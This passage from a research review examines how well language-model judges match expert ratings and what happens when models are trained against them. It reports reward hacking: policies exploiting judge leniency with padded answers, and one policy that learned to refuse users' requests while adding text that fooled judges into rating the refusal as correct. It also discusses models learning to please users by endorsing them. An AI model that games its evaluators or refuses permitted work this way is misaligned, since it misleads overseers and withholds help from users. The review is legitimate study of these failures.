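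These rates give the lay majority a J of 0.46, almost the same as for Soothe (0.45) and Reframe (0.47). So lay readers could tell endorsing replies from others about as well as they could soothing replies, but they were more reluctant to say that a reply endorsed the user.

The lay raters' low kappas on Endorse also partly reflect how little they agreed with one another. The reliability of a single lay rating was only 0.08, out of a perfect 1. Even a judge that matched the shared lay opinion exactly should correlate at only about 0.45 with the average of three such ratings. The 0.34 to 0.41 in the table is close to that limit, so it doesn't show that lay people as a group see endorsement differently from counsellors. The gap on Soothe is more convincing, because the limit there is about 0.73 and the judges reached only 0.40 to 0.42.

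The lay ratings of helpfulness matter more for training. The replies written as a friend endorsed the user more and reframed less than those written as a therapist. On a scale from 0 to 4, lay people rated the friend's replies 2.87 for helpfulness and the therapist's 2.78, a difference that could be due to chance. Their ratings therefore barely distinguished two kinds of reply that the judges, following a detailed rubric, could tell apart. The lay raters were reading about other people's problems, and someone in distress might rate the replies differently.

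### Finding faults in counselling answers

For *CounselBench*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) recruited 100 mental health professionals to rate answers to 100 questions from CounselChat, a public forum where therapists reply to anonymous posts. Each question had three answers from language models and one from a therapist, and five professionals rated each answer. Nine language models then judged the same answers. The table shows average overall scores out of 5.

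| Rater | Llama 3.3's answers | GPT-4's answers | Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers | Therapists' answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 4.29 | 3.28 | 3.26 | 2.60 |
| GPT-5 | 3.92 | 3.10 | 3.43 | 3.17 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.67 | 3.79 | 4.10 | 3.79 |
| GPT-4 | 5.00 | 4.57 | 4.89 | 4.33 |

Most judges scored answers too high, which alone would do no harm in GRPO. The greater problem is that GPT-4 gave all of Llama's answers full marks, so GPT-4's overall score would provide no training signal if Llama were the policy. GPT-5 used more of the scale, and its scores were closest to the professionals'.

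The paper also criticises the judges for ranking Gemini above GPT-4, because the professionals ranked Gemini last among the models. But the professionals' scores for the two models differed by only 0.02, so this is weak evidence against the judges.

The judges' failure to find harmful wording is better established. At least two professionals flagged each of 111 sentences as toxic, a label that covered dismissive and stigmatising language. Seven of the nine judges flagged none of these sentences, and the other two flagged one and three. However, most of the sentences came from human therapists, and the judges' instructions didn't explain that "toxic" included dismissive language. The professionals also often disagreed with each other. Only about a fifth of the sentences that any of them flagged for toxicity, factual errors or unlicensed medical advice had a second professional's support.

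Another test precisely defined six faults, such as recommending a specific medication or speculating about symptoms. Ten professionals wrote 120 questions designed to provoke these faults, nine models answered them, and five other professionals marked whether each answer had the fault its question was meant to provoke. Eight judges matched these verdicts 63% to 74% of the time. On average across the published rates, the professionals found the fault in about 26% of answers, so a program that never reported a fault would also have matched them about 74% of the time.

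That share, together with each judge's accuracy and F1, gives approximate error rates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best judge by F1, missed about 43% of the faulty answers and wrongly flagged 25% of the sound ones, which gives a J of about 0.32. GPT-5's J was about 0.30 and GPT-4's about 0.15. Only one professional marked each answer, so some of the judges' apparent errors may be the professional's.

Whether the judges were too lenient or too strict depended on how the researchers asked the question. When asked for a general rating, judges reported unlicensed medical advice in at most 5% of the models' answers, compared with 7% to 14% for the professionals. In the later test, the researchers gave GPT-4.1 a definition and an example of a specific medication suggestion, and it found such suggestions in about 49% of answers. The professionals found them in about 7% of a separate sample from the same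 models. A developer who rewrites a lenient judge's instructions could therefore make it far too strict.

Like *CounselBench*, *Roleplaying with Structure* (2025) found judges too generous. Its panel of judges gave nearly perfect scores to simulated therapy sessions. Clinicians were more critical, and their scores correlated only moderately with those of two of the judges. The judges agreed more closely with one another than with the clinicians, as in Chi and colleagues' study. In *HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), three judges also ranked 20 models almost identically on mental health questions. As with other panels of judges, this consistency may come from shared errors.

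### Early results on diet and mental health

*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) was the first careful comparison in this field, but it is now dated. Ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists chose between answers from GPT-4o and the older GPT-3.5. Each group compared 25 pairs, and GPT-4 judged the same pairs.

| Field | Experts with one another | GPT-4 with experts | GPT-4 told to act as an expert |
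|---|---|---|---|
| Diet | 75% | 64% | 68% |
| Mental health | 72% | 60% | 64% |

With 25 pairs, the 95% interval around the 60% is about 41% to 77%, and the four-point improvement from the expert role is one pair. The written explanations are more informative than the percentages. GPT-4 tended to equate clarity with detail, while the experts preferred short answers that wouldn't overwhelm a client. GPT-4 also overlooked advice that the experts considered harmful, such as suggesting a likely diagnosis from a few vague symptoms.

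Chi and colleagues' results show that newer judges do better on emotional support when they have detailed criteria. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) suggests that another early comparison in mental health found little agreement because it used 10-point scales and overly broad criteria. But none of these newer studies repeats the comparison with dietitians, so the 64% to 68% is still the only figure here for diet.

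### When clinicians disagree about risk

The highest agreement figure comes from conversations about suicide, self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse. In *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated 151 conversations between chatbots and simulated patients, with at least three clinicians rating each conversation. A GPT-4o judge matched the clinicians' final verdict on 94.2% of items, while pairs of clinicians agreed on 89.4%.

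Agreement varied widely between the items behind this average. About 59% of the comparisons concern clinical judgement or general therapeutic conduct, where the judge matched the clinicians 99% to 100% of the time. Chatbots nearly always do well on these items, so a program that always awarded full marks might do almost as well as the judge. Agreement on whether the chatbot had explored the risk properly is more useful, because chatbots differed most on these items. The judge agreed with the clinicians on them 87.0% of the time, and the clinicians agreed with each other 82.1% of the time. Vowels and colleagues don't report kappas or the two error rates, and the 94.2% seems to include conversations they used to tune the judge's instructions.

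Psychiatrists agreed far less in a study that asked them for broader ratings. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to score 360 chatbot replies on eight aspects of safety and quality. The reliability of their scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, and they disagreed most about replies on suicide and self-harm. The clinicians in *K-Bench* also had particular trouble with suicide, agreeing on the severity of a patient's risk only 65.7% of the time.

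Some of the psychiatrists' disagreement came from how harshly they scored, which would not affect GRPO. Their average scores differed by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. But interviews showed that they also had different ideas of a good reply. One put safety first, another prioritised keeping the person engaged, and the third emphasised cultural context. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores may therefore favour a reply that none of them would choose.

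### Learning to please

Users can approve of answers that professionals dislike. For each question, *CounselBench* used the therapist's answer with the most votes from forum users, excluding answers that were too long, yet the professionals gave these answers the lowest overall scores. The voters hadn't seen the models' answers, so they might have preferred those too. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), users and therapists both rated models' answers above therapists' answers for clarity, respect and supportiveness, but the therapists were still reluctant to recommend the models for anything beyond general information.

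If a judge predicts users' approval better than it predicts experts' opinions, the policy may learn to please users rather than give good advice. Even a slight preference could be enough. Suppose four of eight replies endorse the user's account, and the judge scores them 0.1 points higher than the other four, which are otherwise equal. GRPO subtracts the group's mean score from each reply's score and divides by the group's standard deviation, so the endorsing replies get an advantage of +1 and the others −1, the same as if the gap had been two points. In practice, other differences between the replies would dilute the effect.

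Szymanski and colleagues suspected that judges had this bias because developers usually train models on the preferences of ordinary users. In a follow-up, lay raters agreed more with GPT-4 when it judged without an expert role. But Chi and colleagues' judges were closer to the counsellors than to the lay raters, though on Endorse the inconsistency of the lay ratings could explain the difference. A judge's preferences probably depend a lot on its instructions. It is safer to ask a judge whether a reply states someone else's motives as fact than whether the reply is helpful.

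Chi and colleagues point out that agreeing with a user can be right, for example when someone has treated that person unfairly. Their raters recorded whether a reply endorsed the user, not whether the endorsement was justified, so detecting endorsement accurately isn't enough to determine the reward. A rubric that penalised every endorsement could train a model to respond with doubt to people who deserve support.

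### The missing outcomes

These studies compare ratings of text, and none followed people to see whether the advice helped. Chi and colleagues looked only at the first reply to a post, so they couldn't tell whether endorsement prolongs distress or worsens a conflict. The patients in *K-Bench* were simulated, so they had no outcomes to measure.

Expert opinion is a poor substitute for some of this evidence. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians predicted suicide risk only slightly better than chance. Predicting a suicide attempt is harder than recognising a bad reply, but the finding is a reason not to treat agreement with clinicians as proof that advice is safe. For decisions about careers, family finances or ending a relationship, it isn't clear which experts a judge should agree with.

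## What happened when models were trained on judges in these fields?

Training on judges' verdicts usually raised models' scores in medicine, law, finance and writing, even when other language models did the final scoring. It also made the answers much longer, and in medicine they seem to have become worse in ways the rubrics didn't measure. No doctors, lawyers or professional writers graded the trained models' answers in the studies below, so almost all of the evidence comes from language models.

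### Twelve judges for the same medical questions

Gunjal and colleagues reported that rubric rewards could raise a model's HealthBench score, but left open how good the judge has to be. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on HealthBench questions for about 100 steps, varying only the judge. Three reference judges (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) then scored the trained models.

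The reference judges also marked a separate set of answers to measure how closely each training judge agreed with them. The paper gives accuracy, precision (the share of accepted criteria that were really met) and recall (the share of met criteria that the judge accepted). Together these determine both error rates, and therefore J. The last three columns show scores on 100 hard questions.

| Training judge | F1 | J | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 1.7B |
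|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | – | – | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.31 | – | 0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
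| Grok 4.20 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.32 | – | – |
| Ministral 14B | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.29 | – | 0.21 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Mistral 4 Small | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.27 | – | 0.20 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

The judge that agreed most with the reference judges wasn't reliably the best one to train on. Gemma 4 31B and Gemma 4 26B, two open models from Google, both took the 8B policy to 0.34, although the 31B model agreed with the reference judges noticeably more. Gemma 4 26B was also far cheaper than Claude Opus 4.6, at about $0.45 per 1,000 answers graded compared with $133.

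Agreement was still a fair guide, with one large exception, the Qwen3 8B judge. The correlation between J and the 8B policy's score is about 0.34 across all the judges. It is about 0.86 without the Qwen3 8B judge, and about 0.67 without LFM2 24B as well.

That judge had a J of 0.55, about the same as Qwen3 235B and Grok 4.20, yet all three policies trained on it finished below their starting scores. Self-grading can't fully explain this, because the two smaller policies got worse too. Plesner and colleagues don't know the cause. One possible clue is that the judge failed to return a verdict on 8% of criteria in an earlier screening test, more than any other judge in the table.

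Apart from this case, weak judges did better than the random-flip experiments would suggest. Training with the two judges whose J was about 0.33 improved the 8B policy 60% to 70% as much as training with the best judge. In the Python experiment by Rad and colleagues, a J of 0.3 preserved at most 40% of the improvement. Some of the difference is probably because a rubric reward averages about a dozen verdicts per answer. The 60% to 70% figure is also easier to reach because it is measured against the best judge, which was far from perfect.

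Weak judges did more harm to smaller policies. Training with LFM2 24B, a judge whose verdicts were little better than guesses, left both smaller policies worse than before. The 1.7B policy's answers shrank from 808 tokens at step 9 to about one token by step 49.

Results on easier questions were also less encouraging than the table suggests. Plesner and colleagues combined the hard questions with 40 ordinary ones in a weighted score. The 4B policy's weighted score rose from 0.38 to only 0.41 with its best judges, and fell with four of its eight judges. The weights imply that its score on the ordinary questions alone fell from about 0.52 to 0.47 even with Gemma 4 31B as the judge. With only 40 questions, that drop could be due to chance, but the 1.7B policy shows a similar one.

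Among the 8B runs, the judge's false positive rate explained about 4% of the variation in final scores and its false negative rate about 1%. This fits the view that false positives are more dangerous, but both percentages are small. Plesner and colleagues didn't repeat the runs under controlled conditions, so differences of one or two points between judges mean little.

### Law and finance

The only results for law and finance come from the same paper, which used PRBench questions and the 8B policy. These runs lasted about 50 steps. With only 225 legal and 269 financial questions, the policy trained on each one more than 20 times. PRBench gives credit for avoiding mistakes, so its scores aren't comparable with HealthBench's. The table combines hard and ordinary questions.

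| Training judge | J, finance | Score, finance | J, law | Score, law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | – | 0.23 | – | 0.30 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.41 |
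| gpt-oss-20b | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.21 | 0.34 | – | – |

Every judge improved the policy, and most improved it by nearly the same amount. In finance, training on any of six judges with a J between 0.57 and 0.73 produced a policy that scored 0.45 or 0.46. Even LFM2 24B produced about half the largest improvement.

The exception is gpt-oss-120b, which agreed well with the reference judges, but training with it produced the lowest score in law and the second lowest in finance. Answer length may be the reason. In all the PRBench runs, answers grew from about 2,000 tokens to nearly 5,000, which was the limit. With gpt-oss-120b as the finance judge, the share of answers cut off at the limit rose from 9% to 96%. An answer cut off before its recommendation will probably miss some criteria, however accurate the judge. The limit may also have hidden differences between the other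 judges, since answers grew towards it with all of them.

### Longer training with a weak judge

A short training run may end before the model learns to exploit the judge. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B for about 475 steps on medical questions and, separately, on scientific ones. They did this once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with gpt-oss-120b, and checked the results with a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

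On the untrained policy's answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical verdicts and 75.8% of scientific ones. The stronger gpt-oss-120b agreed on 92.1% in both fields. The paper's percentages for agreement, false positives and false negatives add up to 100%, so each is a share of all verdicts, and the error rates depend on how many criteria were met. The panel gave the untrained policy about 25% of the rubric points in medicine and 30% in science. The table therefore assumes that either 25% or 50% of criteria were met.

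| Judge and field | FPR (25% / 50% met) | FNR (25% / 50% met) | J (25% / 50% met) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 14% / 21% | 27% / 14% | 0.59 / 0.66 |
| gpt-oss-120b, medicine | 6% / 10% | 13% / 6% | 0.81 / 0.84 |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 26% / 40% | 18% / 9% | 0.56 / 0.52 |
| gpt-oss-120b, science | 7% / 11% | 10% / 5% | 0.83 / 0.84 |

J depends little on the assumption. It is roughly 0.6 for the weak judge in medicine and slightly lower in science, compared with more than 0.8 for the strong judge.

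Mahmoud and colleagues tracked the judges' errors during training with an *exploitation rate*. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated what share, by weight, all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science.

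The starting figures in medicine are about what ordinary error would produce. If 25% of criteria are met, false positives make up 36% of the criteria GPT-4o-mini accepts and 18% of those gpt-oss-120b accepts. Ordinary error could therefore explain the strong judge's steady 15% to 21%, even if the policy exploited nothing. The weak judge's rise to 65% needs another explanation. One possibility is that the policy ran out of real improvements, which would raise the share of new credits that are wrong even if the judge became no easier to fool.

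Scores on HealthBench suggest the policy did get worse. GPT-4.1 graded the policy's answers to the same 1,000 questions throughout training, and the table shows the scores as percentages.

| Step | Trained on GPT-4o-mini | Trained on gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| 100 | 25.5 | 26.6 |
| 200 | 29.3 | 30.3 |
| 350 | 28.5 | 31.9 |
| 450 | 27.7 | 31.6 |

The policy trained on the weak judge peaked at step 200 and then lost about a fifth of its improvement. The paper reports a 25% loss, but the loss calculated from its scores is 19%. Random errors with a J of 0.6 should slow learning rather than reverse it, so at least some of GPT-4o-mini's errors were probably exploitable. Two larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same rise in the exploitation rate.

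These scores may also help explain why so many judges looked interchangeable to Plesner and colleagues. The policies trained with the weak and strong judges were only about one point apart on HealthBench after 100 steps, but nearly four points apart by step 450.

Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort more than 53,000 criteria that judges had wrongly marked as met, by the cause of the mistake. In about a third of the cases, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a requirement. In another third, it gave credit for something that the answer implied but never stated. In the rest, it accepted a loose match, such as a related concept or an answer that was merely on the right topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one. The mix of causes was almost the same for both judges and changed little during training, so the policy seems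 to have exploited the same kinds of leniency more often.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found a similar peak and decline when training Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reference judge. On hard medical questions, the reference judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600. On scientific questions, it fell from 67.5% to about 46%. The training judge's scores kept rising in both fields.

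The scientific results also show how much worse a judge can become at grading answers it has helped to produce. Late in training, Claude accepted about 50% of the criteria, and GPT-4o-mini accepted almost all of those plus another 37% of the total. GPT-4o-mini therefore accepted about three-quarters of the criteria that Claude rejected, which gives it a J of roughly 0.25. Its J was above 0.5 on the untrained policy's scientific answers in the previous study, although that study used a different policy, rubrics and reference judges.

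Yang and colleagues tried to prevent this by ignoring a random 30% to 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step, so that no shortcut would raise the score every time. When they ignored 50%, reference scores late in training improved by 2 points in medicine and 7 in science. Peak scores changed much less, so stopping training when scores peaked would have achieved most of the benefit.

Finding that moment requires a signal other than the reward. Mahmoud and colleagues used one that needs no judge. They gave the policy the rubric and had it write answers, then measured how much less probability it assigned to the same answers without the rubric. In all four main runs, this gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score.

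### When the rubric is at fault

A more accurate judge can't fix a rubric that rewards the wrong things. Mahmoud and colleagues compared medical answers from the untrained policy with those from the final policy trained with gpt-oss-120b as the judge. The three panel members preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when they judged the same answers without it.

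When the panel rated answers without the rubric, it scored the trained policy's about one point higher for completeness on a seven-point scale, but 0.9 points lower for factual correctness, 1.1 lower for relevance and 2.9 lower for conciseness. The answers had nearly tripled in length. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, and only 9% depended on the answer being correct or leaving something out. A policy could therefore gain points by adding material and lose very little if some of it was wrong or irrelevant.

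This comparison doesn't establish that doctors would prefer the untrained policy. The panel was instructed to pay special attention to false claims and to rate conciseness separately, which put long answers at a disadvantage. And in the study by Feng and colleagues, judges without a rubric predicted doctors' overall preferences poorly.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) used a standard closer to doctors' opinions. HealthBench includes consensus criteria, written by physicians, about whether an answer makes the right decision for the particular user. One criterion is whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly or buries it in other text. The researchers kept these criteria out of training and called the score on them *appropriateness*. They called the score on HealthBench's ordinary rubrics, which are specific to each question, *coverage*.

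They trained Qwen3-4B for 300 steps on medical questions with several kinds of reward. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, marked the answers.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Sum of criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Sum of criteria, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Same criteria in groups, all or nothing | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
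| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| Rewritten groups with failure conditions | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |

Training with the usual reward raised coverage by 5.5 points but cut appropriateness by more than half. Appropriateness fell similarly in an 8-billion-parameter model, from 62.5 to 29.5. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained 4-billion-parameter model replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria.

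The researchers blame the way the reward adds up the criteria, because an answer that misses the crucial decision can recover the lost points by meeting easier, less important criteria. They tested this by editing the untrained policy's answers and rescoring them. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, less than harmless rewording changed it.

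Their solution is to put related criteria in a group that earns points only if the answer satisfies all of them:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

$W_k$ is the total weight of group *k*, and $q_i$ is 1 if the answer satisfies criterion *i* and 0 if it doesn't. In the sodium bicarbonate rubric, for example, recommending about 150 mEq (5 points) and explaining why the correction is partial (4 points) could form a group. Rollout 4, which gives the dose but not the reason, would then get 0 of the 9 points instead of 5.

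Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. The full method, which also rewrites each group as a short description with conditions for failing it, recovered slightly more. Asking the judge for one overall score on the original checklist worked equally well, so the improvement doesn't depend on all-or-nothing groups. None of these rewards returned the policy to its original level of appropriateness. Points from different groups still add up, so adding material still raises the score.

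Judge error also contributed to the fall. When a model from the training judge's family marked the physicians' criteria, appropriateness dropped by only 8 points, compared with 28 when DeepSeek marked them. Before training, the model from the judge's family accepted 27.5% of the criteria while DeepSeek rejected them. After training, the share was 44% to 46%, so the policy had probably learned to satisfy models from that family in particular.

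The score also fell sharply, from 33.7 to 14.4, when a third model, GPT-5.6-luna, did the marking. The fall is therefore well supported, but its size depends heavily on the judge. Against existing physician verdicts, DeepSeek's macro-F1 was 0.62, slightly below the 0.65 between physicians. It was weakest at judging how complex a response should be, where it scored 0.45 against the physicians' 0.57. That is a concern because the answers changed mainly by becoming much longer.

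### Dialogue, writing and science

The same study trained separate policies for general dialogue, writing and science. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna then compared each policy's answers with the untrained model's, without seeing a rubric or knowing which model wrote which answer. The table leaves out ties and pairs on which a judge's verdict changed when the order of the answers was reversed. The last column shows the change in a general appropriateness score, also from DeepSeek. This score covers whether an answer deals with the main request first, suits the user, avoids repetition and is open about uncertainty.

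| Field | DeepSeek preferred the trained policy | GPT-5.6-luna preferred the trained policy | Change in general appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 34% | 6% | −28.9 |
| Science | 99% | 10% | −11.2 |
| Dialogue | 76% | 55% | −7.1 |
| Writing | 100% | 99% | +16.0 |

Both reference judges preferred the trained policy in writing and dialogue, although GPT-5.6-luna's preference in dialogue was slight. They disagreed almost completely about science. The trained policy's scientific answers were more complete but less focused, which DeepSeek evidently rated as an improvement and GPT-5.6-luna did not. With either judge alone, a developer would have reached a confident conclusion about science, but no expert assessed which judge was right.

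Results were most consistent in writing. Scores on WritingBench also rose, from 49.2 to 64.6. The researchers can't explain why training on the same kind of reward helped writing but harmed medical answers. They raise the possibility that models trained on writing work new material into the text instead of adding it at the end.

The near-unanimous preference is weaker evidence than it looks, because language models share some preferences in prose that professional writers don't. A policy trained to score well with one model could therefore score well with two others without writing anything readers would like better.

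### Answers that fooled the reference judge

Reference judges can also share a weakness that the policy learns to exploit. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used gpt-oss-120b as the reference judge and fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models to imitate its scores. It then trained three policies on general requests for up to 1,200 steps, with the smaller models as judges. Agreement in the table is Krippendorff's alpha between each training judge and the reference judge.

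| Training judge | Agreement | Policies' final scores from the reference judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no written reasoning | 0.88 | Low |
| 14B, no written reasoning, with rubrics | 0.90 | Low |
| 8B, reasons in its own way | 0.86 | Low |
| 4B, imitates the reference judge's reasoning | 0.86 | High |
| 8B, imitates the reference judge's reasoning | 0.89 | High |

Agreement didn't predict the outcome. Two judges with an alpha of 0.86 led to opposite results, and the judge with the highest agreement led to a bad one. The outcome depended on whether the judge had learned from the reference judge's written reasoning as well as its scores.

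In at least one case, the high scores did not reflect good answers. The scores of the policies trained on the last two judges rose slowly for most of the run, then jumped somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000. The researchers read about 100 answers from one of these policies, which had started as Llama-3.1-8B, and found that it now declined users' requests and added text that led judges to rate the refusal as the right response. The reference judge still scored these answers highly after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against this tactic.

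The trick also worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1, which preferred this policy's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on the creative writing section of Arena-Hard. The policy, a small model that had learned to avoid the task, ranked above Gemini 2.5. Policies that started from two Qwen models did worse on this test, so the result depends partly on the starting model.

The writing policies in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* may not have cheated, since they trained for only 300 steps and the jump in Liu and colleagues' experiment came much later. But a high win rate from language model judges can't rule out cheating, and Liu and colleagues discovered it in their experiment only by reading the answers.

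### How much of this rests on human raters

People had only a small part in all five studies.

| Study | Who scored the trained policies | What people contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 | Two reviewers checked 50 of Claude's verdicts |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 | Experts marked about 6,400 criteria on other models' answers |
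| *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GPT-5.6-luna and others | Physicians wrote the consensus criteria, and their earlier verdicts tested DeepSeek |
| Yang and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Physicians wrote the medical test's rubrics |
| Liu and colleagues | gpt-oss-120b, GPT-4.1 | The researchers read about 100 answers |

The two reviewers in the first study, both experts in rubric data, found no mistakes in Claude's 50 verdicts, but with a sample that small, the error rate could still plausibly be as high as about 6%. The three reference judges disagreed with one another on 9% to 16% of a larger set of criteria, so at least some of them have an error rate above 6%.

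The best check on the reference judges is the set of expert marks that Mahmoud and colleagues used. In medicine, the panel's members had a macro-F1 of 80 to 81 (out of 100) against the experts, compared with 80 for the strong training judge, gpt-oss-120b, and 76 for the weak one, GPT-4o-mini. Because gpt-oss-120b matched the experts about as well as the panel did, there is little reason to assume that the panel was right when it rejected a criterion that gpt-oss-120b had accepted. The evidence against GPT-4o-mini is stronger, because it agreed less with both the experts and the panel.

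The experts in that check marked answers by GPT-4 models that had not been trained against any of these judges. The panel may match experts less closely on answers by a model trained against a judge. None of the five studies had experts mark such answers.

The most direct test would be to have experts compare pairs of answers, one from the policy before training and one from after, without knowing which was which. About 200 independent comparisons would have an 80% chance of detecting a 60–40 preference in either direction. This would take much less work than Feng and colleagues' survey of physicians. None of the five studies trained a policy specifically on counselling or personal advice, so that field has no trained policy to compare yet.
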